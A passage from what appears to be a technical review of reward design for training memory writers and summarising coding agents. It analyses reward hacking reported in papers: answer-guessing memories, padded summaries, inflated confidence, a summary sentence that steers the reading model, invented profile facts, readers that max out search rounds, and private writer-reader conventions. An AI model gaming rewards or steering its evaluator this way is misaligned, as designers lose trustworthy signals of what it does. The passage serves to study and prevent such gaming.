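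A memory that contains only the answer can be legitimate, since a writer that has found the evidence may sensibly discard it and keep the conclusion. A writer that is gaming the score can produce an identical memory, so a designer has to check earlier versions to see whether the answer appeared before the writer had read anything to support it.

Rewards for intermediate steps can encourage early guesses. Shi and colleagues reward each memory revision for the change in

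recall(a, mₜ) = (words of the answer that appear in mₜ) / (words in the answer)

The printed formula reverses the two arguments. Under the paper's definition of recall, it would measure the share of the memory's words that appear in the answer, so a memory would score highest if it contained only words from the answer. The accompanying description suggests that the version above was intended.

Over a whole document, the rewarded changes in recall add up to the final recall minus the initial recall, so a writer gains nothing overall by repeatedly deleting and restoring the answer. But the formula gives full credit to a correct guess at the first chunk, and it does not penalise extra words. If the question asks who chaired the audit committee, a memory that lists every director earns the full amount as long as the chair is on the list. The final-answer reward limits this strategy because the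 reader must still choose the right name.

Shi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model nevertheless answered more questions correctly than MemAgent at every document length they tested. With 6,400 documents per question, it scored 80.8% against MemAgent's 75.8% on the kind of questions used in training, and 50.3% against 44.7% on a different set. Their agent could also search old memories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. But it suggests that training can produce real improvement even when a model can earn reward by guessing.

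Information gain has the same weakness as word recall. Writing the correct answer into the memory raises that answer's probability, whether or not the writer found any evidence for it. Han and colleagues warn that over-optimisation could produce memories that are closely tied to the expected answer but omit important qualifications. A memory of the auditors' report might record the company's profit correctly but leave out the warning that the figure depends on disputed contracts.

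They did observe a different shortcut when they replaced the answer in the gain formula with the question, reasoning that a useful memory should be relevant to the question and so make its wording easier to predict. The share of attempts in which the final memory simply repeated the question rose rapidly during training, but stayed close to zero with the original formula. Repeating the question uses up space without adding information, since the reader receives the question anyway.

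The table gives scores on three benchmarks: CorpusQA, which requires evidence from many documents; LongMemEval, which covers long conversations; and RULER, which hides relevant passages among distractors.

| Training reward | CorpusQA | LongMemEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.6 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| Correct answers | 16.4 | 10.0 | 34.7 |
| Correct answers and gain for the answer | 19.5 | 12.8 | 36.8 |
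| Correct answers and gain for the question | 18.2 | 8.0 | 26.2 |

Adding the gain for the question to the reward led to lower scores on two of the three benchmarks than rewarding correct answers alone. This is unusually direct evidence of gaming in a memory writer, because the researchers identified both the repeated text and a reward that explains it. But the study was small, using one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 512 training examples. On a fourth benchmark, every version scored below 0.3%, too low for a useful comparison.

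Restricting the reward to successful attempts also mattered. When Han and colleagues rewarded information gain on failed attempts, alone or together with successful ones, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. They attribute this to noisy memories in the failed attempts. The collapse may have come from unstable training rather than a shortcut, but it shows that a score that ranks fixed passages almost perfectly can still be a poor reward.

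Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One Memory*, try to reward the evidence itself. They argue that two attempts with equal answer scores can differ in how relevant their evidence is, how faithful their notes are and how much they repeat. They therefore train a second model to score every decision to search, save a note, skip a result or stop. This model is given the correct answer and the supporting passages. On the LoCoMo benchmark of long conversations, their agent scored 61.0, compared with 58.7 for the best earlier method in their table.

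Under this reward, a guess without a source should earn less than a note based on the right passage. But the reward depends only on the second model's scores, not on whether the final answer is correct, so the risk of gaming moves from the answer key to a learned scorer, which may have its own faults.

### Keeping everything

A writer can also avoid selecting information by keeping as much as possible. Extra text may contain the answer to some question, and it doesn't lower the score if the reader can ignore the irrelevant parts. In the running example, the 256-token limit prevents the writer from keeping everything.

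Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed specification gaming in a LinkedIn project, which they describe in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to summarise a member's profile, professional records, searches and job applications, which together averaged 5,000 tokens. A larger, frozen model then read the summary with a job advert and predicted whether the member would apply.

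Without any restriction on length, the summaries grew so quickly that Arora and colleagues stopped training early. They describe this as reward hacking and suggest that longer summaries are more likely to include words that help the prediction. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth, and a penalty on length held the summaries at around 150 tokens.

Long summaries can be useful, but they fail to condense the text, which is the reason to have a summary. Arora and colleagues' later results also show that more text doesn't always help. They measured a production model's predictions by ROC-AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.747 with 750 tokens of the original text and 0.769 with summaries from their best writer.

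The SAGE project guards against a related form of padding by reducing the reward according to the share of duplicate relations in the graph. This should discourage exact copies, but a writer could still store the same fact in different words without penalty.

### Keeping only what the questions ask

Under a tight limit, a writer must choose what to omit, and the training questions determine which omissions won't lower its score. For example, the writer that collects names and dates drops the auditors' reasons. It doesn't need to see the individual questions to do this, only to know their usual form.

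In the SAGE experiments, Wang and colleagues tested writers on material unlike their training data. A writer trained on general knowledge questions helped the reader find 44.8% of the supporting passages in HaluMem, a benchmark of memory errors in long conversations. Training on HaluMem raised this to 70.8%. It also raised the share of questions whose answers a judge could infer from the retrieved text, from 29.9% to 43.8%.

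This gap may exist because the writer has learned what one kind of question requires, but it could also exist because conversations differ from encyclopaedia articles. A clearer test would use the same documents and change only the questions, for instance by asking about the auditors' reasons after training on questions about names and dates.

Whether such narrowness counts as gaming depends on the designer's purpose. LinkedIn uses its summaries to predict job applications, so a summary can omit a member's hobbies and still serve that purpose. An ordinary memory has no such fixed purpose, so a writer that prepares only for familiar questions lacks the skill the designer wanted.

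### Rewards for a confident reader

Arora and colleagues found that even with a single purpose, the way they scored the reader's prediction changed what the summaries contained. Their first reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one. Their second also depended on the reader's confidence:

R = log P(yes) − log P(no) if the member applied
R = log P(no) − log P(yes) if the member did not

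The first reward scores a correct prediction the same at 60% confidence as at 99%. The second gives 0.41 and 4.60 respectively. Arora and colleagues intended the second to be a more informative training signal, but found that it led the writer to concentrate on a few decisive features, mainly the member's recent activity, and to neglect details from other sources that would have changed the prediction only slightly.

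They also trained a third version, in which the reader ranked several jobs. GPT-o1 then judged the summaries from all three versions for accuracy, coverage and conciseness, and people checked its judgements. Accuracy is the extent to which the sources support the summary's claims, coverage is the share of the sources that the summary reflects, and conciseness is lower when the summary repeats itself.

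| Reward | Accuracy | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Confidence in the correct prediction | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Correct ranking of jobs | 89.0% | 78.7% | 96% |

The confidence reward made summaries less accurate and much more repetitive. Coverage hardly changed, so it does not confirm the narrowing. Coverage may have failed to detect it, because a summary can reflect a source while keeping very little from it. The evidence for narrowing is mainly Arora and colleagues' own reading of the summaries and an example they published, based on synthetic data.

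The formula also encourages excessive confidence. Arora and colleagues limited the reward to between −4 and 6 to keep training stable, and they used equal numbers of applications and non-applications. A summary that makes the reader extremely confident of "yes" for every job would therefore receive 6 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of 1. An honest summary that leaves the reader 73% confident and correct 73% of the time would average only about 0.46. The simpler reward would rank the two summaries correctly, at 0.50 and 0.73.

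With equal limits, pure guessing would no longer raise the average reward, but exaggerating confidence still would whenever the reader is right more often than wrong. Arora and colleagues do not give this explanation, and their results don't show how much of the problem it accounts for.

### Text that steers the reader

If the reader's confidence earns reward, a writer can try to produce it directly. The published example from the confidence reward describes a member interested in cloud computing and database jobs, then adds, "The relevance score for these job types is extremely high". Arora and colleagues list no relevance score among the inputs, and the sentence works as an instruction to the reader about what to predict.

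Some summaries also ended with an unrequested ranked list of jobs that the member might like. Arora and colleagues considered these lists potentially useful but hard to verify. The extra material had always appeared in a new paragraph, so they gave a reward of −1 to any summary with more than one paragraph, and they report that this was enough to keep the summaries grounded. But the rule only checks layout, so it would not catch the sentence about relevance in the published example, which is printed as a single paragraph.

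A milder form of steering is to add plausible facts. When one member's profile contained only a current role and education, the summary added skills such as public speaking and Microsoft Office. Arora and colleagues present this as a benefit for members with little data, since reasonable guesses can improve predictions. It would be a fault in a memory meant to record what the source contains. Auditors are often concerned about weak internal controls, so the equivalent in the running example would be adding that these auditors were.

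The project succeeded despite these problems. With summaries from a model rewarded for correct predictions, the production model's ROC-AUC rose from 0.743 to 0.769, and job applications rose by 1.2% in a two-week online test of the deployed system. Twenty LinkedIn employees rated their own summaries at about 4 out of 5 for both content and factual accuracy. A reader-based reward can therefore teach a model to select useful information, provided that the designers notice and correct the shortcuts.

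### Supporting passages or correct answers

A designer can reward the writer for leading the reader to the right passages, for making the answer inferable, or for both. In the SAGE project, Wang and colleagues compared these choices with four measures:

- precision, the share of retrieved passages that support the answer;
- recall, the share of supporting passages that the reader retrieves;
- deducibility, a judge's yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer follows from the retrieved text;
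- answer score, the word overlap between a language model's answer and the correct one.

The hybrid reward is a weighted average of these measures. The table shows the results of separate training runs.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Deducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from the pretrained reader only | 0.838 | 0.818 | 0.510 |
| Recall | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.502 |
| Precision and recall combined (F1) | 0.839 | 0.881 | 0.497 |
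| Deducibility | 0.861 | 0.892 | 0.517 |
| Hybrid | 0.902 | 0.917 | 0.522 |
| Hybrid with a frozen answer model | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.526 |

The recall reward gave higher precision and recall than the first run, but slightly lower deducibility. This would be expected if the writer had learned to point to the right passages without making the answer easier to work out. The run with a frozen answer model had the highest deducibility, but lower precision and recall than the plain hybrid. Wang and colleagues suggest that feedback from answers may make the writer concentrate on evidence that directly supports the answers.

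The differences in deducibility are too small to support either interpretation with confidence. The recall run is only 0.008 below the first run, and the frozen answer model is only 0.004 above the plain hybrid. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of each figure would be about 0.016. The paper gives no margins of error for these results.

The run that rewarded recall achieved lower recall than the runs that rewarded F1 or deducibility, which is another reason for caution. Either rewarding recall was a poor way to increase it, or results vary considerably from run to run. Repeating the runs would help show which explanation is right.

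Recall varies from 0.818 to 0.917 across these runs, while deducibility stays between 0.497 and 0.526. Even when the reader retrieved more than nine-tenths of the supporting passages, the judge rated only about half of the answers as deducible from them. Finding the right passages therefore does not ensure that the reader can answer, although a strict judge could also account for part of the gap.

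### Memory held in the surroundings

Some memory tasks in reinforcement learning don't involve text. In the T-maze, an agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and must remember it until it reaches a junction, where the cue determines which way it should turn. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a series of corridors, each with a new cue that replaces the last. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one.

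An agent might solve such a task without remembering the cue internally. If the corridor were two squares wide, it could walk along the left side after a left cue and the right side after a right cue, then turn at the junction according to which side it was on. This strategy would fail in Shchendrigin and colleagues' maze because the agent observes only how far along the corridor it is, so its position at the junction is the same for both cues.

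The wide corridor is a thought experiment. Shchendrigin and colleagues remark that agents in first-person 3D benchmarks often rely on perceptual shortcuts instead of long-term memory, but this broader claim doesn't establish that those agents stored information in their position.

Using the corridor in this way would be gaming if the purpose were to compare internal memory systems, because an agent with no such memory could earn a perfect score, making the comparison meaningless. If the designer only wants the agent to turn correctly, it is a legitimate solution, like leaving an umbrella by the door as a reminder to take it.

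The same distinction applies to a coding agent that saves notes in a project file before compaction removes its history. Saving notes is good practice if the file will still be there when the agent needs it. But if the designer is testing how well the agent's summary preserves information, the file lets the agent pass with a poor summary. To find out whether the agent relies on the file, the designer can remove it and see whether the agent still succeeds. In the maze, the designer can run the same kind of test by moving the agent to the other side of the corridor.

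## Writer and reader trained together

If the reader is fixed, a lasting rise in its score has to come from a change in what the writer gives it. Many projects train the reader as well. MemAgent uses one model to write the memory and to answer from it, and a coding agent that compacts its history has to continue from its own summary. The score can then also rise because the reader has become better at the task, or because the writer and reader have developed conventions that another reader would misunderstand.

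A designer can separate these effects by testing trained and untrained components in all four combinations. Let S(w, r) be the score of writer w with reader r, where the subscript 0 marks an untrained component and 1 a trained one. The total gain is

S(w₁, r₁) − S(w₀, r₀) = W + R + F

where W = S(w₁, r₀) − S(w₀, r₀) is the gain from replacing only the writer, R = S(w₀, r₁) − S(w₀, r₀) is the gain from replacing only the reader, and F is the remainder. F is positive when the trained components do better together than their separate gains would predict.

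Suppose joint training raises accuracy in the running example from 0.40 to 0.70. The trained reader scores 0.60 with the untrained writer's memories, and the untrained reader scores 0.45 with the trained writer's. Then R is 0.20, while W and F are only 0.05 each. The reader may have learned that auditors in the training reports usually object to how a company counts revenue, and may give that answer whenever the memory contains no reason. F could come from a habit such as always recording last year's profit and then this year's, without labels. The trained reader has learned the order, but a person reading the memory couldn't tell which figure was which. The training reward depends only on S(w₁, r₁), so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

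### A reader that improves by itself

Tang and colleagues trained a writer and a reader together, both based on the same 8-billion-parameter model, to compare this with their usual method of training only the writer. The reader had to find entity clusters (all the mentions of one method, dataset, task or metric) and relations between entities that appear in the same reported result. The researchers scored each reader with and without the memory. The writer in the second row of the table was trained with a different, frozen reader.

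| Pair | Clusters, no memory | Clusters, with memory | Relations, no memory | Relations, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer and reader trained together | 44.7 | 44.9 | 17.5 | 20.1 |
| Trained writer, untrained 8B reader | 34.3 | 44.5 | 12.8 | 20.4 |

The two pairs have almost the same scores with memory, but the memory adds 10.2 points on clusters for the untrained reader and only 0.2 for the jointly trained one. Joint training raised the reader's score on clusters without memory by 10.4 points. The memory still adds 2.6 points on relations for the jointly trained reader, compared with 7.6 for the untrained one.

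This reader had more room than usual to improve on its own because it always receives the current chunk of the paper along with the memory. It can learn from the training labels which entities count as important and how to present its output. A reader that receives only the memory has less to learn from, although it can still learn which answers are common.

The comparison doesn't show whether the jointly trained writer produced poor memories or the trained reader no longer needed good ones. Giving the jointly written memories to the untrained 8-billion-parameter reader would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report this test. A ceiling on the score is an unlikely explanation, since an untrained 32-billion-parameter reader scored 45.2 without memory and still gained 5.5 points from the separately trained writer. The paper gives little detail on the joint training,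 so a poorly tuned run could account for part of the difference.

In *MemLife*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared writer training with reader training more directly. Their system answers multiple-choice questions about video from a camera worn all day. A 9-billion-parameter writer describes each 30-second segment in text, and a reader based on the same model searches the descriptions to answer the questions. The writer's reward depends on whether a description is true to the video, contains facts that the training questions need, and appears in the reader's search results. The reader's reward is the average of its accuracy and its recall, defined here as the share of questions for which it retrieves some of the relevant evidence. The table gives results, in per cent, for new people in the training dataset and for a different dataset.

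| Trained component | Accuracy, same dataset | Recall, same dataset | Accuracy, different dataset | Recall, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 80.5 | 52.8 | 48.4 |
| Writer | 60.4 | 81.5 | 56.6 | 50.6 |
| Reader | 61.0 | 89.5 | 51.4 | 59.0 |
| Writer and reader | 63.1 | 88.0 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| Reader, accuracy reward only | 66.1 | 73.7 | 49.8 | 42.8 |

Rewarding the reader for accuracy alone, with the memory left unchanged, produced the highest accuracy on the training dataset. The reader's score rose by 9.6 points, about two and a half times the gain from training the writer. This reader learned to answer after a single search and retrieved relevant evidence less often than before training. It may have become better at reasoning from what it found, or it may have learned patterns in the questions and answer options. Testing it with an empty memory would help distinguish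 these explanations.

On the dataset not used for training, the same reader lost 3.0 points, while training only the writer added 3.8. Xiong and colleagues suggest that one search is often enough for the short histories in the training dataset but not for longer ones. The losses are small, since 3.0 points is 15 of 500 questions, but both runs that trained the reader lost accuracy on this dataset.

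These results also give a rough estimate of F, assuming that the components in the "writer and reader" row resemble those trained separately. On the training dataset, W is 3.9 points, R is 4.5 and F is −1.8. On the different dataset, W is 3.8, R is −1.4 and F is −1.0. The separate improvements partly overlap, and there is no sign of a convention specific to the trained pair. But the paper does not specify whether the two components were trained at the same time, which is when such a convention would be most likely to develop.

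The reader also exploited its reward, always using all ten available rounds when the reward included recall but no penalty for long searches. Xiong and colleagues count a question as successful if any search returns relevant evidence, so an extra search can raise recall but never lower it. They responded by giving a reward of −1 to any training attempt that used all six of its rounds, a limit they set to reduce the cost of training.

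### Language drift

Research on cooperating agents offers clearer evidence that a pair can develop its own conventions. These studies usually train a speaker and a listener on a task they can complete only by exchanging messages. In language drift, the messages start as ordinary language and move away from it because the reward depends only on success at the task.

Lee, Cho and Kiela demonstrated this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). One agent translated French into English, and another translated the English into German. Both had first learned from ordinary translation examples. Joint training then rewarded them for producing the right German, without checking the English. The German improved while the English became a worse translation of the French. A designer who measured only the German would have concluded that both agents were improving.

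The researchers tried two remedies. One rewarded English to which a language model assigned high probability, which protects grammar but not meaning. The other rewarded English that matched the picture paired with each sentence. Using both worked best. The KL penalty in many memory projects resembles the language-model remedy, so it may prevent broken language without ensuring that the words keep their usual meaning.

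In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman studied a game in which a speaker describes a picture and a listener has to pick it out, and they also tested the descriptions on people. They distinguished three kinds of drift: descriptions that are no longer grammatical, descriptions that no longer match the picture, and fluent, relevant descriptions that people interpret differently from the trained listener. The third kind is the hardest to notice by reading. The method that worked best with human listeners drew candidate descriptions from an ordinary captioning model and used the game only to choose among them. This limits drift because the speaker can choose only descriptions that the captioning model would produce.

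These experiments use short messages and models much smaller than current memory agents, so they show that drift can happen but not how often it affects memories. In a small test on memories, Tang and colleagues trained two existing memory systems, MemAgent and HiMPO, together with their readers, and then replaced each trained reader with the same untrained 14-billion-parameter model. This model scores 40.0 on entity clusters without any memory.

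With the new reader, MemAgent's score rose from 49.9 to 50.9, so a model that had taken no part in the training could clearly understand its memories. HiMPO's score fell from 43.3 to 37.7, slightly below the new reader's score with no memory. A private convention between the writer and its original reader would explain the drop, but so would poor notes. HiMPO's memories averaged the full 256 tokens allowed, compared with about 64 for MemAgent's, and much of that text may have distracted the new reader.

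### One model that summarises and continues

Joint training goes furthest in coding agents, where a single set of weights writes the summary and continues from it. Cassano and Rush describe how Cursor trains its Composer model this way. When the context reaches a fixed length, the software inserts a short request for a summary. The model has some space to think before it writes, and it also keeps a few records, such as its plan and remaining tasks. A training attempt may contain several summaries. The final reward applies to every token the model produced, so a successful attempt reinforces its summaries along with its code.

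Composer's summaries average about 1,000 tokens. Cassano and Rush compared the trained method with a carefully tuned prompt, thousands of tokens long, that specifies nearly a dozen sections for the summary and produced compacted contexts averaging more than 5,000 tokens. They report that the trained method halved the error caused by compaction on Cursor's internal benchmark, whether the software triggered a summary at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens.

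This is good evidence that training improved the whole system, but it doesn't measure the quality of the summaries separately. Composer had practised continuing from its own short summaries, which probably gave those summaries an advantage over longer ones in an unfamiliar format. Cassano and Rush report no test in which another model continued from Composer's summaries.

The company published one complete summary, from a task that required the model to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. It reduces more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 in readable English. It records the files the model changed, the errors it fixed and a serious remaining fault (the program ended without drawing a picture). It also lists possible causes and next steps for "the next assistant". One line is confusing because it first implies that a compiler setting was necessary, then explains that turning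 it off fixed the crash, but another programmer could probably continue from this summary. A single example selected by the company cannot rule out drift in other summaries, but it shows that training with a shared reward can produce notes that outsiders understand.

Li and colleagues use a similar reward in CompactionRL and give more detailed results. They chose not to score summaries separately because a hand-designed measure might miss details needed to continue the task. To show that summaries matter, they ran an untrained coding agent on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and changed only the model that summarised the agent's history. The agent solved 49.0% of the tasks with summaries from one outside model, 50.5% with its own summaries, and 55.5% with summaries from a stronger outside model.

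The agent's own summaries were therefore not the most useful to it. The stronger model may have preserved more useful information, but it could also have contributed ideas, because the summary prompt includes a request for plausible next steps. A good suggestion about where to find the bug would raise the score even if it appeared nowhere in the agent's history. Task success rewards both kinds of help, although only the first is the skill of selecting and preserving information.

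Li and colleagues then trained two models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. One version of the training used compacted histories but excluded the summary tokens from the update, so only the agent's other output was directly reinforced. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when every model used compaction. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent completes tasks by running commands.

| Training | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
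|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summary tokens excluded | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| With compaction, all tokens included | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, both models achieved about 70% of their total gain without direct training on the summaries. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all of the gain depended on including the summary tokens in training. A rise in task success can therefore come mainly from better work after compaction or mainly from summary training, depending on the benchmark.

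Even this comparison does not completely separate the writer from the reader, because both use the same weights and training the agent's actions can also change its summaries. Li and colleagues found that summaries became shorter during training when they excluded the summary tokens, and longer and more detailed when they included them. Their evaluations of faithfulness and usefulness for continuing the task suggest that the trained summaries are better.

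A shared final reward makes it difficult to credit the right summary. If the software treats each stretch between compactions as a separate attempt, an early summary receives credit as though success had followed immediately. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the advantage of each token by

(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of tokens the model produces in later stretches, and γ and λ are settings that determine how quickly credit fades. If γλ is 1 − 1/15,000, a summary followed by 15,000 tokens of later stretches keeps about 37% of its credit. Omitting this correction lowered GLM-4.5-Air's result on SWE-bench Verified from 66.4% to 63.0%. The correction accounts for distance, but not for whether the agent actually used the summary. A useless summary still gains credit if the agent recovers the missing information and succeeds.

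### Rewarding unchanged behaviour

Jiang and colleagues address this problem in RECAP by adding a reward for each summary's effect on what the agent does next. They reason that a good summary should leave the agent behaving as it would have with its full history. After a compaction, they calculate the probabilities of the agent's next tokens twice, once from the summary and once from the original history. The distortion is

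D = Σ KL(π(· | summary, later steps) ‖ π(· | full history, later steps))

with the sum taken over every token of the agent's actions until the next compaction or the end of the task. The summary's extra reward is −D.

Suppose an agent with its full history would run the tests next with probability 0.9 and reread a file with probability 0.1. A summary that omits the recent repair changes both probabilities to 0.5, giving a distortion of 0.51 for this choice. A summary that mentions the repair changes them to 0.85 and 0.15, giving a distortion of 0.01. The second summary earns a higher reward, even if the agent eventually succeeds with both.

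RECAP also trains the actions that follow the summary. Each token gets an additional advantage equal to the log of the ratio between its probability given the full history and its probability given the summary. In the example with the poor summary, running the tests gets log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 and rereading the file gets log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. This trains the agent to act from the summary as it would have acted from the history. Both signals are added to the usual reward for completing the task.

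Jiang and colleagues tested them separately on a 4-billion-parameter model. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of difficult search questions.

| Training signals | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Task success and summary reward | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Task success and action signal | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| All three | 62.8% | 51.1% |

Each signal alone made only a small difference, and the summary reward alone lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus. Together they raised accuracy by 4.6 and 4.3 points on the two benchmarks, in each case more than the sum of their separate effects. This suggests that the summary and the agent's use of it need to improve together. The SWE-bench Verified result is more reliable, because the BrowseComp-Plus scores varied by several points between evaluation runs.

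Training a model to read differently can evidently change how it writes. Adding the action signal, which gives no direct reward to summary tokens, cut average summary length by 59% on BrowseComp-Plus and 42% on SWE-bench Verified.

The full-history comparison discourages a private convention, since the summary has to lead to actions that also make sense given the original record. But it also preserves mistakes. If the agent would have misdiagnosed a bug with its full history, a summary that leads to the same misdiagnosis has low distortion. An agent could also lower D by acting the same way whatever its context contains, or by finishing sooner, since D adds up over tokens. The reward for task success discourages both. With the summary reward alone, tool calls per task on SWE-bench Verified rose from 158.9 to 180.3, so those agents did not generally learn to finish early.

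### Writing for one reader

The main argument for joint training is that a summary should suit its reader. A coding agent that can already use a programming library doesn't need the summary to explain it, while a weaker reader might. A writer trained with a different reader would learn to include unnecessary information or leave out information that the actual reader needs.

The agent may also need practice in working from summaries. Li and colleagues tested GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench Verified before and after training it with CompactionRL. With a single window of 160,000 tokens and no compaction, the share of tasks it solved rose from 59.5% to 61.8%. With compaction, which allowed it up to four windows of 80,000 tokens, the share rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. The larger token total made almost no difference before training, so most of what the model learned on this benchmark seems to have been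 how to work with compaction. That skill includes both writing summaries and working from them, and training only a writer would leave out the second.

Shorthand that only one model understands is not specification gaming if that model is the only intended reader and recovers the right information from it. It becomes a fault when the designer also wants people to inspect the notes or other models to use them, because the reward does not penalise notes that confuse these other readers.

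Training the reader can also weaken abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, an untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 36.5 at finding and labelling individual mentions in a paper, a task that earned no reward. The trained readers in MemAgent and HiMPO scored 23.5 and 24.2, but they had only 8 billion parameters, so training may explain only part of the gap.

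These drawbacks may be small for a coding agent whose summaries last only until the task ends, since the same weights write and read them. They are larger for a personal memory meant to last for years. Its developers will probably replace the reader several times, and each new reader will have to interpret notes that an earlier writer and reader developed for their own use.

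## Freezing the evaluator

A designer can rule out gains from the reader by using a frozen evaluator, whose weights and prompts stay the same while the writer trains. R and F in the decomposition above are then zero, so the whole gain equals W, the gain from the writer. He, Narayan and colleagues point out in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* that separating the two sources of improvement otherwise takes a lot of work when one model compresses a text and another works from the result.

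Even with a frozen evaluator, part of any change in the score is sampling noise, because the reader and the judge may both sample their outputs at random. The choice of questions adds more noise. In the running example, an accuracy of 0.60 on one report's ten questions has a standard error of about 0.15. Over a hundred reports, the standard error falls to about 0.015 if the questions are independent.

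Freezing also lets the designer compare scores from different training steps, as long as the documents and questions are the same. A rising curve is hard to interpret if the standard of marking may have changed during training. GRPO itself works without this comparison, because it compares only attempts in the same group.

A commercial judge can change even when the designer leaves it alone, because its supplier may release a new version. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a paid service that returns the probability that a response is harmful. When the supplier released a new version, they scored 4,324 stored items again, at a cost of 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. On the dataset with the lowest agreement, the measured rate of harm would shift by 1.8 percentage points if all the disagreements went the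 same way, with no change in the responses. This is small, but larger than some of the margins between competing memory writers.

### A writer with a frozen reader and judge

For this reason, Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained only the writer in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*. Their model, from Tencent, has 30 billion parameters and works inside existing memory frameworks. These programs use a model to decide what to record from a conversation, then store the records in a memory bank and retrieve some of them when a question arrives. The team first trained the writer to imitate a larger model, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

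In the second stage, the software divides a conversation into chunks of about ten exchanges. The model being trained makes eight attempts, each starting from a copy of the same memory bank, and writes records for up to five chunks in each attempt. The framework then retrieves records for a set of questions. A frozen answer model uses those records to answer the questions, and a frozen judge grades the answers, with each model seeing only part of the material.

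| Model | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Writer (in training) | The current chunk and some existing records | The questions and their answers |
| Answer model (frozen) | A question and the retrieved records | The answer key |
| Judge (frozen) | The question, the answer, the answer key and a marking scheme | The retrieved records |

An answer model with access to the key could answer correctly from an empty memory. Fei and colleagues hide the records from the judge because they want the reward to reflect any confusion the records cause. Suppose the bank contains the auditors' objection but also an older record that they had approved the accounts. A judge that saw both might give credit because the right fact is there, even though the answer model had relied on the outdated one. Hiding the records should also make it harder for a writer to influence the judge, because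 a sentence addressed to the judge would have to pass through the answer model first.

The score for chunk t is

s(t) = local(t) + 2 · joint(t) − 0.3 · growth(t)

The local term is the average mark on questions about that chunk, including a few trap questions about material not worth storing. The joint term comes from questions that need several chunks. The judge marks these against a list of the facts each chunk supplied, so one answer can earn credit for chunk 2 and none for chunk 4. The last term penalises a memory bank that grows quickly. The update compares the eight attempts chunk by chunk, whereas MemAgent applies one final result to every revision. An answer may still contain a chunk's facts for reasons other than the stored record, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prove that a particular record caused the answer.

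They also tested the judge before using it. For each question they prepared five answers: the reference answer, a paraphrase, a partial answer, a plausible wrong answer and a refusal. The judge should give the first two full marks, the partial answer some credit, and the last two nothing. In a pilot, faithful paraphrases averaged 0.90 out of 1, so the judge penalised different wording much less than ROUGE does.

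This test can catch a judge that is too strict about wording or too generous to plausible errors. But the five answers are all kinds the designers anticipated, so the test doesn't cover unusual answers that a trained writer's memory might produce.

Frozen weights don't protect against faults in the surrounding software either. Fei and colleagues once found that the memory bank was not carrying over from one group of chunks to the next. Training looked healthy because the files existed and the rewards were above zero. They now reopen a saved bank and look for a known record before training begins.

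The final evaluation kept everything in each framework fixed except the writer. Each score below is an average of six measures. The last column includes a fourth framework that the writer had not trained on.

| Writer | Mem0 | Hy-Memory framework | MemOS | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writer | 54.02 | 60.55 | 50.51 | 55.49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.43 | 60.53 | 50.50 | 54.62 |
| Starting model | 40.20 | 50.39 | 49.05 | 47.66 |

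The trained writer scored nearly 8 points higher on average than its starting model. Every writer was tested with the same answer model and judge, so the improvement must come from the stored records. The gain varied widely, at 13.8 points on Mem0 but only 1.5 on MemOS. The lead over Claude Opus 5 is much less certain. It averages 0.2 points across the three frameworks in the table, and Fei and colleagues treat the margins of 0.01 and 0.02 as a tie. They used a fixed 20% sample of each benchmark and trained the writer once.

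It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The starting model had been through neither stage, and the paper gives no score for the writer after imitation alone. Fei and colleagues list other comparisons that they have not yet run:

- scoring each chunk separately or a whole group of chunks together;
- crediting particular chunks or giving all of them the same credit;
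- training with and without the trap questions and the growth penalty;
- marking answers by degree or only as right or wrong;
- training on one framework or several.

They also have not yet measured how often the judge's scores match people's, or how much those scores depend on its prompt. The results support the recipe as a whole but don't show the effect of any single part.

### A scorer that the writer learned to exploit

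If a frozen evaluator overrates a certain kind of text at the first training step, it will still overrate it at the thousandth, so training can keep making that text more common throughout the run.

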